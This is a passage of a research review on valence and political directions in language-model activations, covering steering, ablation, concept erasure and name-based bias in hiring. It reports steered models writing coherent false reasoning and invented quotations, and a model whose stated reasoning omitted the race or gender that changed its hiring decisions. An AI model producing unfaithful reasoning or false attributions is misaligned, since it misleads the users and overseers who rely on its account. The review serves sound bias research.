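The readings nearly match, but the directions are only moderately similar. This can happen when a model sorts items into two well-separated groups, because almost any direction that crosses the gap ranks them similarly. Suppose four statements have the activations (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Along the direction (1, 0), their readings are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Along (0.6, 0.8), they are 0.68, 0.52, −0.52 and −0.68. The two sets correlate at 0.99, although the cosine between the directions is only 0.6.

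The axes in the table are clearly related but not identical. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a correlation near zero. The "near-perfect alignment" that Lu and colleagues describe applies only to the readings on these tasks.

### False reasoning that fits the answer

Steering changed the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. Lu and colleagues asked the model to judge claims about alphabetical order, such as "ice" comes before "house", and to write out its reasoning before answering. When they steered it toward accepting that false claim, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet and concluded that the claim was right. They call this a coherent hallucination because the conclusion follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning contains a false statement.

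A second test used 30 yes-or-no questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Full-strength steering against the correct answer multiplied the odds of a coherent hallucination, relative to sound reasoning, by about 19 compared with no steering. In the alphabet task, it multiplied them by about 11. Steering could also change which facts the model selected. When asked about toads and frogs, the model listed their differences when steered toward "no" and explained how they are related when steered toward "yes". If naming a person or group had a similar effect, the model could answer selectively without saying anything false.

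On more open questions, the model argued for whichever side the researchers steered it toward. They asked it to evaluate 30 debatable claims, including "Aliens have visited Earth." At full steering strength, 66.7% of its arguments were still sound when they steered it toward rejecting the claims, but only 36.7% were when they steered it toward supporting them. This may be because the list included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience that are hard to defend with true statements.

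In all eight models, steering changed judgements of values and headlines, and steering against the correct answer led to more coherent hallucinations on the factual questions. The evidence from the alphabet task is narrower because the researchers excluded four models that got fewer than 80% of the answers right without steering. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier and have had post-training, so the study doesn't show whether base models or current leading models have the same axis.

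### Truth, or readiness to agree?

The axis may have more to do with agreement than with truth. Supporting a value statement, calling a claim right and answering "yes" are all ways of agreeing. Pushing a model toward agreement would make it accept false claims, and pushing it the other way would make it reject true ones. Lu and colleagues observed both effects. Even the word pairs don't fully rule this out, since people also use "correct" to agree.

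The letter-order task gives some support to this reading. The researchers measured how well the axis predicted each model's own answers and the correct answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma 2, the axis scored 1.00 for the model's answers and 0.71 for the correct ones. Gemma was right only 51% of the time, so the axis was evidently tracking what the model accepted as true. Six other models showed the same pattern to varying degrees. Qwen2.5-72B was the exception, at 0.94 for its own answers and 1.00 for the correct ones, which suggests that its activations sometimes contained the right answer when its reply was wrong.

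Lu and colleagues partly accept this interpretation, since they named the axis the "valence-assent axis". They suggest that the axis affects whether a model endorses a claim, but expect it to have little influence on a direct calculation such as 3 + 8. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because calling a headline positive doesn't involve agreeing with it.

Negated statements would help separate truth from agreement. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work in which a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with whether a statement was affirmative or negative. Adding negated statements separated the two. For Lu's axis, researchers could ask "Is it false that 'b' comes before 'a'?", where the correct answer is "yes" but the statement inside the question is false. They would also need to account for any bias toward answering "yes" or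 "no", since *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" regardless of what the question meant.

A model's agreement with a position can also differ from the answer it writes. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Ministral almost always followed the user's stated view on public policy. Yet a probe on its activations identified the side the model itself favoured with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. So "assent" may combine at least an evaluation of the claim and a decision about how to reply.

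Steering is also limited as evidence about ordinary use because strong steering can push activations far from anything the model normally computes. Lu and colleagues chose the widest range of strengths over which the model's average answer kept moving in one direction, without limiting it to the shifts that ordinary text produces. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering toward joy left the text fluent, but steering toward anger produced garbled profanity. The false reasoning in Lu's experiment was coherent, so it wasn't a breakdown of that kind, but a politician's name may move the activations much less than steering did. Patching, as Tigges and colleagues did it, comes closer to ordinary use because it copies values that the model computed while reading real sentences.

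### More than one kind of "good"

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that a model's different judgements interfere with one another unequally, which is evidence against a single scale for everything good. The researchers wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action was unrelated to the number of grammatical errors. The correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, and that of a similarly correct sentence about paying for clean water projects at 9.29.

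Morality affected ratings of grammar, but grammar hardly affected ratings of morality. The directions in the models' activations showed the same asymmetry. Two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rated grammar and morality almost completely independently.

A second test, closer to the question about names, used the prices of real products. Each sentence put a product next to a good or bad act, such as a Casio watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation, or an IKEA clock beside someone selling fake cancer medicine. The models rated how much the product was worth. The act has no bearing on the price, yet Qwen2.5-7B's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and only 0.30 with the retail price. The problem persisted in newer models such as GPT-5.4 nano, whose ratings correlated at 0.46 with morality and 0.61 with retail price.

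Cho and colleagues also reversed the moral direction while Qwen2.5-7B rated the products. Its ratings then matched real prices better, with the correlation rising from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Their other checks suggest that general positive or negative sentiment doesn't explain the link between morality and price. The results fit a set of related directions better than a single axis. In some layers, sentences with a higher reading for morality even had a lower one for economic value.

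Positive and negative valence may also involve different layers of a model. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) on pairs of emotional and neutral sentences. One pair matched "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" with a neutral sentence about receiving an email, and another replaced "accepted" with "rejected". Venkatesh copied the activations from the emotional sentence into the neutral one, layer by layer, and recorded where this changed the model's next word most. The effect peaked 14–27% of the way through the layers for bad news and 53–66% for good news.

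That could mean the two don't share one scale, but the measurement leaves room for doubt. The list of "negative" replies contained words such as "okay", "noted" and "fine", so the score partly measures how warm a reply is. Words like "rejected" may also be easier to recognise in early layers than good news. The method's description doesn't specify whether the peak is the largest change in either direction, which matters because bad news should lower the score. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) gives a simpler reason to doubt that one direction holds all the information about sentiment. Without the valence axis, a retrained probe could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

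### A preference direction that also separates true from false

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied valence through models' choices between tasks. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, fiction and harmful requests, and recorded which task the model chose to do. They calculated a score for each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. On new tasks, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

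The researchers trained the probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones. The average readings of the two groups differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. This supports the idea that "good" and "true" overlap in a model's activations. A less surprising explanation than a shared axis of judgement is that post-training rewards assistants for true answers. A direction that reflects which outputs are preferable should therefore give true statements higher readings, even if the model doesn't use that direction to decide what is true.

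Steering worked in only one of the two models, Gemma. When the researchers added the direction to one task and subtracted it from the other, Gemma's chance of choosing the first task ranged from 1% to 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. They found no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. They also found several perpendicular directions that predicted preferences, and they don't claim that the direction they used is the only one.

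By default, harmful tasks had much lower readings than harmless ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the readings for tasks about cheese. Across this and similar instructions, changes in the readings closely matched changes in the models' choices. This direction can therefore reflect an attitude to a named thing, at least when the prompt states the attitude outright.

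### Reading a politician's ideology from activations

The most direct tests of politicians' names come from work on ideology. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians who served between 2019 and 2021. They trained a probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between words, to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score from the head's activations. This score is calculated from voting records and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

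The best probe in each model ranked politicians outside its training data with a correlation of about 0.85. With randomly shuffled scores, the correlation was around 0.15. More complex probes did no better overall than linear ones.

Party membership probably accounts for most of the 0.85 correlation, because American politicians fall into two clearly separated parties. If the parties were the same size, a probe that recognised only party and ordered the members of each party at random would reach a correlation of about 0.75. Since the probes score higher than that, they seem to pick up some differences within parties too.

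They learned something more general than a list of names. Without further training, they ranked 400 news outlets by political slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Steering along the same directions also made essays on issues such as immigration and abortion more liberal or more conservative.

However, ideology is different from valence. Elizabeth Warren and Rand Paul are at opposite ends of the scale, but neither end is good or bad. Joe Manchin's position near the middle marks him as a moderate, but models may not describe him neutrally. Kim and colleagues also asked the models to write in a politician's voice, and text that imitates Paul well can have little to do with how a model describes him.

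Ideology and valence could still be correlated, since several studies found lower scores for right-wing politicians. But ideology leaves a lot unexplained. For instance, Donald Trump scored far below the average for right-wing politicians in the name-substitution test by Elbouanani and colleagues. To separate ideology from valence inside a model, researchers could compare politicians who vote alike but have very different reputations.

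*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether emotion can change models' political answers. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered three models along directions for emotions while the models answered the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that helps voters compare parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left and negative ones moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions.

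This suggests that emotional valence and political position can affect each other without being the same thing. The result is weak evidence that attitudes to parties are fixed, because a ranking changes only when one party overtakes another, and small shifts in policy answers may not be enough to cause that. The evidence also comes mostly from one small model. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer to 89% of the questions whatever the steering, and Gemma 2 9B did so for 95%.

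### From a name to a factual answer

For valence to affect factual answers about a person, the person's name would have to move the model's activations along a general valence direction, and that movement would have to change what the model accepts about the person. The study of social groups by Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues partly supports the first step, because words such as "transgender" changed readings along a valence direction. The results from Lu's steering and the product prices support the second step, but the valence there came from the researchers or from a nearby act, not from a name.

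Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, come closest to testing both steps together. They had models write short passages about two meaningless places, with labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had the models process the same passages again, and steered them along a valence direction only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and had each model choose a zone to continue in. The visible text was identical in every condition, so any difference in choices between conditions had to come from the stored activations.

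In five of the seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone, and negative steering less likely. The valence seemed to attach to the place rather than the visitor. It also changed the models' predictions about what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. A base model showed almost none of this effect, although it had nearly the same valence direction as the post-trained versions. The effect appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. That fits the evidence that models acquire associations early and that post-training affects how they use them.

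When Berg and Kaiser asked for a word-for-word copy of a passage, most models were about as accurate after strong steering as before, although Gemma 3 and Mistral did worse. So a label can acquire a valence that changes a model's choices without changing what the model can recall. But copying a passage is much easier than judging an uncertain claim, and a zone has no reputation from training.

There seems to be no published test of both steps with real names and factual questions. Such a test could also help show what a shared axis would mean in practice, and how its effects would differ from ordinary prejudice. If there is a shared axis, a name's negative valence should push the model toward "no" and make it less likely to accept any claim about that person, even an accusation. Ordinary prejudice should make the model favour claims that fit the person's bad reputation, so it would accept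 accusations more readily.

| Claim about a person whose name has a negative valence | If the name pushes the model toward "no" | If the model favours claims that fit the reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Less likely to accept | Less likely to accept |
| Neutral, such as a place of birth | Less likely to accept | Little change |
| Damaging | Less likely to accept | More likely to accept |

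To test whether valence affects what a model accepts as true, researchers would need true and false versions of positive, negative and neutral claims about equally famous people. Half of the questions should be worded so that "no" means accepting the claim. Researchers could then replace the valence value measured at one person's name with the value from the same question about another person, which would keep the change within the range that real names produce. Neutral claims, such as where a politician was born, would be the most informative, because the politician's record is irrelevant to them but can be evidence about a new accusation.

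## Can the valence be removed, and what is lost with it?

Once researchers have found a direction for valence, they can try to delete it. Ablation takes an activation vector *h* and subtracts the part that lies along a direction *v* of length one:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Suppose *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The reading along *v* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so ablation subtracts 2*v* = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves *h′* = (0.8, −0.6). The new reading along *v* is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

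Every name now has a reading of zero, but zero isn't necessarily neutral. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, it is an arbitrary value to the model. Suppose the readings are usually about 4 at the names of admired people and about 2 at the names of disliked ones. Zero is then lower than the reading for any disliked name, so ablation could make the model treat everybody as worse than disliked. Researchers can instead set the reading to a chosen value *m*, such as the average:

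h″ = h − (h · v − m)v

With *m* = 3, the example vector becomes (2.6, 1.8), which has a reading of 3. Both methods erase the differences between names along *v*, but using the average keeps what the names have in common. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that using zeros can push a model's activations far outside their usual range, which makes its output noisy.

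### Removing a partisan direction

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found and removed a partisan direction in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The training material was 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by party. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party from a single tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a linear probe on the activations at each of the model's 32 layers.

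The measure was AUC, the probability that a random Republican tweet gets a higher reading than a random Democratic one, so guessing would score 0.5. AUC was close to 0.5 in the earliest layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and reached 0.945 at layer 18. A stricter test on tweets left out of the training gave 0.935 at layer 18. Tam chose that layer for the ablation because the direction was stable by then and the change could still affect the text through the remaining layers.

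Tam tried ablation and steering on 150 prompts, mostly about contested policies, and published these five examples of ablation.

| Start of the sentence | The model's continuation after ablation | Remaining lean, according to Tam |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders represents | His Senate seat and presidential campaign | None |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Gains for low-paid workers, costs for businesses | None |
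| Medicare for All would | A step back for patients and doctors | Conservative |
| Repealing Obamacare would | A public health crisis | Left |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A disaster for American democracy | Left |

The last label looks wrong. In 2020, the idea of adding justices to the Court came mainly from Democrats, and the people who called it a disaster were mainly Republicans.

Steering had larger effects. The model called Sanders a champion of the working class when steered to the left, and said he represented "the radical left" when steered to the right. But steering did not always change the model's position. It still opposed repealing Obamacare when steered to the right, and cited medical charities.

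Steering also led the model to invent quotations. The people it named were mostly real and usually belonged to the appropriate side, but Tam could not trace the statements to them. Even the weakest steering produced a warning of a tax increase of 20–30%, attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Steering to the left produced warnings attributed to Harry Reid and Barack Obama. Ablation also produced an invented byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley, which accompanied the sentence about the Supreme Court. An intervention meant to make a model fairer can therefore add false statements about named people.

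Tam offers three explanations for the lean that remained after ablation, and more than one could be true:

- The model leans left overall, because of its training text or its raters' preferences, and this lean is spread through the model instead of lying along one direction.
- Partisanship occupies several dimensions, and ablation removed only one of them.
- Later layers rebuild the partisan signal from other information after layer 18.

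A general lean to the left can't explain the conservative answer about Medicare for All, so at least one of the other explanations probably applies. Later layers could plausibly be rebuilding the direction, since other researchers have seen models compensate for damage to one part, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair. Also ablating the direction at every layer after 18 would test this.

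The direction also measures partisanship rather than liking for a person. A Republican can write about another Republican with contempt and still sound like a Republican. When Tam broke the direction into narrower features, one responded to Republican complaints about taxes, immigration enforcement and censorship, and another to Democratic arguments about voting rights. Removing such a direction might take the party politics out of a description of Sanders, but it would probably have little effect on the valence of someone known for fraud.

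The evidence is limited to one small model and a few published examples. Tam does not report how many of the 150 prompts became neutral or whether removing a random direction would have changed the answers as much.

### The cost to reading sentiment

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) removed a more general valence direction, derived from short stories about eight emotions and a neutral category, by setting it to zero at every layer and every word. Radwan then measured how accurately a classifier could label film reviews as positive or negative. For comparison, Radwan also removed three random directions from each model, one at a time.

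| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing valence | Drop in points | Average drop with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 37.2 | 0.08 |

Removing the valence direction causes much larger drops than removing random directions, so it clearly carries information about sentiment. The control is fairly weak, though, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions holds very little of any activation, and removing it should do almost nothing. A direction with equally large readings but an unrelated meaning would be a better comparison.

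The accuracy figures also come from a separate classifier, not from the models' own answers. Radwan trained it on the normal activations and then applied it to the altered ones. Qwen3 8B's 50.5% is about what this classifier would score by giving every review the same label, which could happen if setting the readings to zero moved every review to the same side of the classifier's boundary. A retrained classifier might still find the sentiment, as one did in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*. The models may therefore have lost less than the table suggests, but then ablation would also have removed less of the valence.

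Tigges and colleagues tested how removing the sentiment direction affects a model's own answers. Pythia lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews, which would be a fall from 100% to 62% for a model that had been right every time on a balanced set. Removing the direction only at commas, where sentiment information collects in Pythia, reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%. Removal therefore impairs performance on this task, at least in a small model from 2023.

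### Why a model needs valence to report condemnation

A model has to represent disapproval to report it. In "Human rights groups condemned the general", much of the difference between "condemned" and "commended" is valence. Ablating valence at every word removes that difference, along with any valence the general's name carries from training. The model may recover some of the meaning from other information, but it could report less reliably who was condemned.

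Limiting ablation to the name wouldn't fully solve the problem, because models can store sentiment from the surrounding text at a name, as Pythia did with John's dislike of parties. The reading at the general's name could therefore combine what the model learned in training with sentiment from the sentence.

One way to separate the two would be to run the same sentence with many names and set each reading to the average for that sentence. The table illustrates this with two names and invented readings.

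| Sentence | Reading at "Merkel" | Reading at "Orbán" | Both after setting to zero | Both after setting to the sentence's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Name] published the report on time. | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| [Name] never published the report. | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.0 |

Zeroing removes the difference between keeping and breaking a promise as well as the difference between the names, while using the sentence's average removes only the latter. There seems to be no published test of the averaging method with politicians. It would be slow, since the model has to process every text several times, and it wouldn't suit a question like "Who is Viktor Orbán?", where the user wants the information that depends on the name.

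### A history of incomplete erasure

For about ten years, researchers have tried to remove unwanted associations, mostly about gender, from computer models of language. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from the vector of every word that isn't inherently gendered, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". Two years later, another team trained vectors that kept most gender information in a single number, which users could drop.

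Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that both methods mostly hid the associations. They used a program to sort the altered vectors of the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words into two groups, without giving it gender labels. With Bolukbasi's method, the groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the change. "Nurse" had lost its direct link to "she" but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Similarly, a politician's name could lose its measured valence but stay close to the names of other people known for scandals.

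Later methods tried to remove everything that a linear classifier could use. One approach from 2020 trains a classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction it relies on, and repeats this until no classifier succeeds. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here *μ* is the average activation, *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. This transformation changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess, by the usual measures of error. The proof relies on the fact that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the groups have the same average activation.

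This fact supports Tam's second explanation. Tam also tried the direction between the average Republican activation and the average Democratic one, which had an AUC of only 0.715. That direction must therefore differ from the probe's, so the two averages would still differ after the probe's direction was removed. A new linear probe could then still detect party at layer 18.

Even perfect linear erasure has limits, because a language model is nonlinear. Suppose the readings for one group of names are −1 and 1, and those for another group are all 0. Both groups average 0, so an ordinary linear probe finds no difference between them, but a program that uses the distance from zero can separate them completely. Nonlinear methods can remove more, but they may also discard more of the vectors. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that the concept became steadily harder to recover as fewer dimensions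 were kept.

A more basic conflict also arises when the property to erase is related to one that people want to keep. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for properties with two values. Suppose disliked names appear more often in texts that report real wrongdoing. Erasing "disliked name" across all the texts must then either destroy the linear signal for wrongdoing or leave disliked names detectable among texts that are alike in whether they report wrongdoing.

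He and colleagues tested this on images, not language. In one experiment, they tried to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a tube while keeping the signs of a collapsed lung. After they applied LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and diagnosis was less accurate. Their own method removes the differences between X-rays with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. A version for names would remove the differences between liked and disliked names separately within damaging and harmless texts, much like taking an average for each sentence.

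The same trade-off appears in language models. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to stop models from guessing "he" or "she" from stereotypes about a job, such as nurse, while keeping factual information about gender, as in the word "waitress". They measured the factor by which the odds of "he" increased with each extra point on a stereotype score and on a factual score, where a factor of 1 means no influence.

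| Llama 3 8B | Influence of stereotypes | Influence of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| After LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| After their method, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

LEACE removed nearly all the influence of stereotypes and more than half the influence of facts. SPLICE, which is designed to preserve the factual signal, kept more of it, but in two Llama 2 models it increased the influence of facts above its original level.

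### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The best evidence that removing a direction can make decisions fairer comes from hiring, where a candidate's name suggests race and gender but shouldn't affect the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and changed only the names. In a simple version, instructions not to discriminate kept differences between groups close to zero. When the prompt also described the company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2% to 11%.

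The researchers then found directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. At every layer and every word, they set the readings to the midpoint between the two groups. In the four open models they tested, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%.

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only slightly in most models: by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Setting the readings to zero instead of the midpoint also worked in Mistral and Gemma 2, but it severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

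When the résumés had no names, models favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The method reduced this gap too, although Karvonen and Marks had found its directions mainly from names.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models. They looked for a set of dimensions that carry race, 500 of the 2,048 in Gemma 2B. They then either set these dimensions to their average over all races or removed them. Their bias score, which runs from 0 (no variation) to 50, measures how much decisions vary with race when the qualifications are the same.

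| Task for Gemma 2B | Change to the activations | Bias score | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| University admissions | None | 13.5 | 55% |
| | Averaged | 5.8 | 60% |
| | Removed | 2.6 | 63% |
| Hiring | None | 8.6 | 64% |
| | Averaged | 5.3 | 67% |
| | Removed | 0.0 | 0% |
| Admissions, profile as a list | None | 9.5 | 41% |
| | Averaged | 3.1 | 4% |
| | Removed | 0.0 | 0% |

In hiring, removal gave a perfect score because the model rejected everybody. The last three rows use the dimensions found with profiles in ordinary sentences. Changing the layout alone, to a bulleted list, made both methods useless. Karvonen and Marks got much better results across different prompts, perhaps because they used larger models and changed only one dimension each for race and gender.

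These results may not carry over to politicians. A fair employer can ignore race entirely, but the valence a model attaches to a politician partly reflects what the politician did. This makes it closer to the problem that He and colleagues describe.

### Hiding names, changing the data, or training for balance

**Hiding the name** is simple and often works when the text contains everything needed for the answer. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese résumés and found that they favoured women. Removing the name eliminated nearly all the effect, while telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. But other details can reveal the same information, as the college groups did. Hiding company names in financial news sometimes made predictions worse, and hiding the name can't help when the user asks about a named person.

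**Changing the training data** could prevent the valence from forming. Developers could remove government propaganda or planted text, both of which researchers have shown can affect models. They could also swap names at random in the training text so that every politician appears equally often near good and bad words, but this would teach the model that the wrong people committed crimes or won elections. Either option could require retraining the model from scratch, and developers couldn't easily correct a mistake afterwards.

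**Post-training for even-handedness** is cheaper, and developers can apply it to every kind of answer. But rewarding balance in some answers doesn't guarantee it in others, and training can overcorrect. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that post-training increased the influence of all three, favoring Black and female candidates and disadvantaging disabled ones.

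*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) suggests that such effects can change quickly. It compared 14 models, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no clear gap. The last result shows that a developer can get close to equal treatment in this task, but the comparison can't establish whether post-training was responsible.

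Equal decisions may also hide differences inside the model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that activations related to expertise differed between demographic groups even when hiring rates didn't clearly differ. Such a difference may be harmless if it doesn't affect the output, but it could also reappear in a new setting, as the racial gap did when Karvonen and Marks added a company description.

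For labelling and scoring, hiding the name is probably the best place to start. For descriptions and factual answers, the model has to know whom it is writing about, so developers need post-training or a change to the activations.

### Three tests for a remedy

A successful remedy has to reduce the influence of names without making the model worse at tasks that valence helps it do. Checking this requires at least three tests, each run before and after the change.

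| Test | How to run it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Less shift under name substitution | Swap names in texts that settle the answer and count the labels that change | Labels still change with the name, or every text gets the same label |
| Unchanged factual accuracy | Ask about flattering, damaging and neutral facts concerning the same people | The model forgets a conviction, softens it or invents a quotation |
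| Unchanged reading of sentiment | Ask whether a text praises or condemns someone, and who is doing so | The model confuses "condemned" with "commended" |

The name-substitution test should include layouts and contexts that the developer didn't use to design the remedy, since changes of this kind undid both the fairness instructions and Nguyen and Tan's method. It should also record how often the model gives each answer, to catch cases like Gemma rejecting every applicant. The model's own explanations can't replace this test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or gender, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning.

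A general knowledge test is too broad to detect which facts a model loses along with the valence. A model could keep its MMLU score and still lose damaging facts about politicians, because few MMLU questions cover such facts. The sentiment test should use the model's own answers, and the researchers should compare the results with the effect of removing an unrelated direction of similar strength.

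None of the studies that changed a model's activations reports on the effect of names, general knowledge and sentiment together. Karvonen and Marks measured the first two. Radwan measured only sentiment, using a separate classifier, and Tam measured none of the three systematically. A useful next step would be to repeat Karvonen and Marks's midpoint method with the names of politicians who have good and bad reputations, then test whether the model can still identify which of them went to prison.

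## Can a model be neutral and still report a bad reputation accurately?

A model can be neutral and still report a bad reputation accurately if neutrality means applying the same rules to everyone, but not if it means sounding equally favourable about everyone. The American financier Bernard Madoff, for example, pleaded guilty in 2009 to a fraud that cost his clients billions of dollars. A model could make his biography sound as favourable as an honest banker's only by leaving out the fraud, playing it down or inventing good deeds.

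People use "neutral" for at least four standards:

- **Equal tone:** the model writes equally favourably about everyone.
- **Same treatment:** the model's judgement of a text stays the same when only the name in it changes.
- **Fair representation:** the model reports the views found in reliable sources, in proportion to how widely those sources hold them.
- **Accuracy about conduct:** the model's account of what people did is true and doesn't leave out the important parts.

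Favourability scores compare tone, name-substitution tests check whether a model treats different names the same way, and some tests compare summaries with their sources. Researchers have done the least work on whether models describe conduct accurately. The table applies each standard to Madoff, to an invented prime minister whom a newspaper accuses of taking a bribe, and to Catholics.

| Standard | Madoff | The prime minister, who denies the bribe | Catholics |
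|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tone | As favourable as an honest banker's biography | As favourable as the opposition leader's | As favourable as a description of Buddhists |
| Same treatment | Paying investors with other investors' money is fraud, whoever does it | The same words get the same label if the opposition leader is the one accused | An act gets the same label whatever the person's religion |
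| Fair representation | Mostly condemnation, because the sources agree | The accusation, the denial and other views of her record | Beliefs, worship, charity and scandals, in proportion to serious coverage |
| Accuracy about conduct | He ran the fraud | She took the bribe or she didn't, and the model may not know which | About 1.4 billion people have no single record |

For Madoff, only equal tone causes trouble, since the other three standards all lead to an unfavourable biography.

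The prime minister is a harder case. Suppose the newspaper is right, but her allies own most of the country's media and repeat her denial. A summary that represents the sources in proportion will make the accusation look weaker than it is. Treating the opposition leader the same way doesn't solve this, because a model can be equally wrong about both of them; for example, a model that treated every accusation as proven would pass a name-substitution test.

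The case for equal tone is stronger for Catholics, because they share no conduct that could justify describing them more coldly than Buddhists. But official inquiries in several countries found that bishops had moved abusive priests to new parishes instead of reporting them, and an accurate account of the Church as an institution has to include that. A single score for "Catholicism" combines descriptions of the believers, the beliefs and the bishops, so a low score is hard to interpret.

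Unequal tone is still a useful warning sign. If two politicians have similar records and a model writes much more coldly about one of them, someone should find out why. But training a model to use equal tone rewards it for hiding what people did. Deleting valence inside the model to equalize its tone could also make it worse at reporting who condemned whom.

### When a name is evidence

A person's record can be a good reason to believe a new accusation. Suppose a newspaper accuses two ministers of taking bribes. Judging by their past conduct, the probability that the accusation is true is 20% for one minister, who has a history of hidden payments, and 2% for the other. These are the prior probabilities, the ones that apply before anyone reads the report. Suppose also that such a report is five times likelier to appear if the accusation is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the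 new odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × 5

A probability of 20% equals odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 5 gives 1.25, which is a probability of 1.25 / 2.25, or about 56%. For the other minister, the odds rise from 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.102, which is a probability of about 9%.

A model that rates the same report as fairly convincing about one minister and unconvincing about the other may therefore be reasoning correctly, even though a name-substitution test would record a gap of 46 percentage points. Stronger evidence makes the gap smaller.

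| How many times likelier the evidence is if the accusation is true | Probability, starting from 20% | Probability, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (it gives no information) | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% |
| 100 | 96% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 99.5% |

If the text already settles the answer, the model's prior about a name should make no difference. The drop in accuracy for North Korea's name in the credibility task therefore counts as an error.

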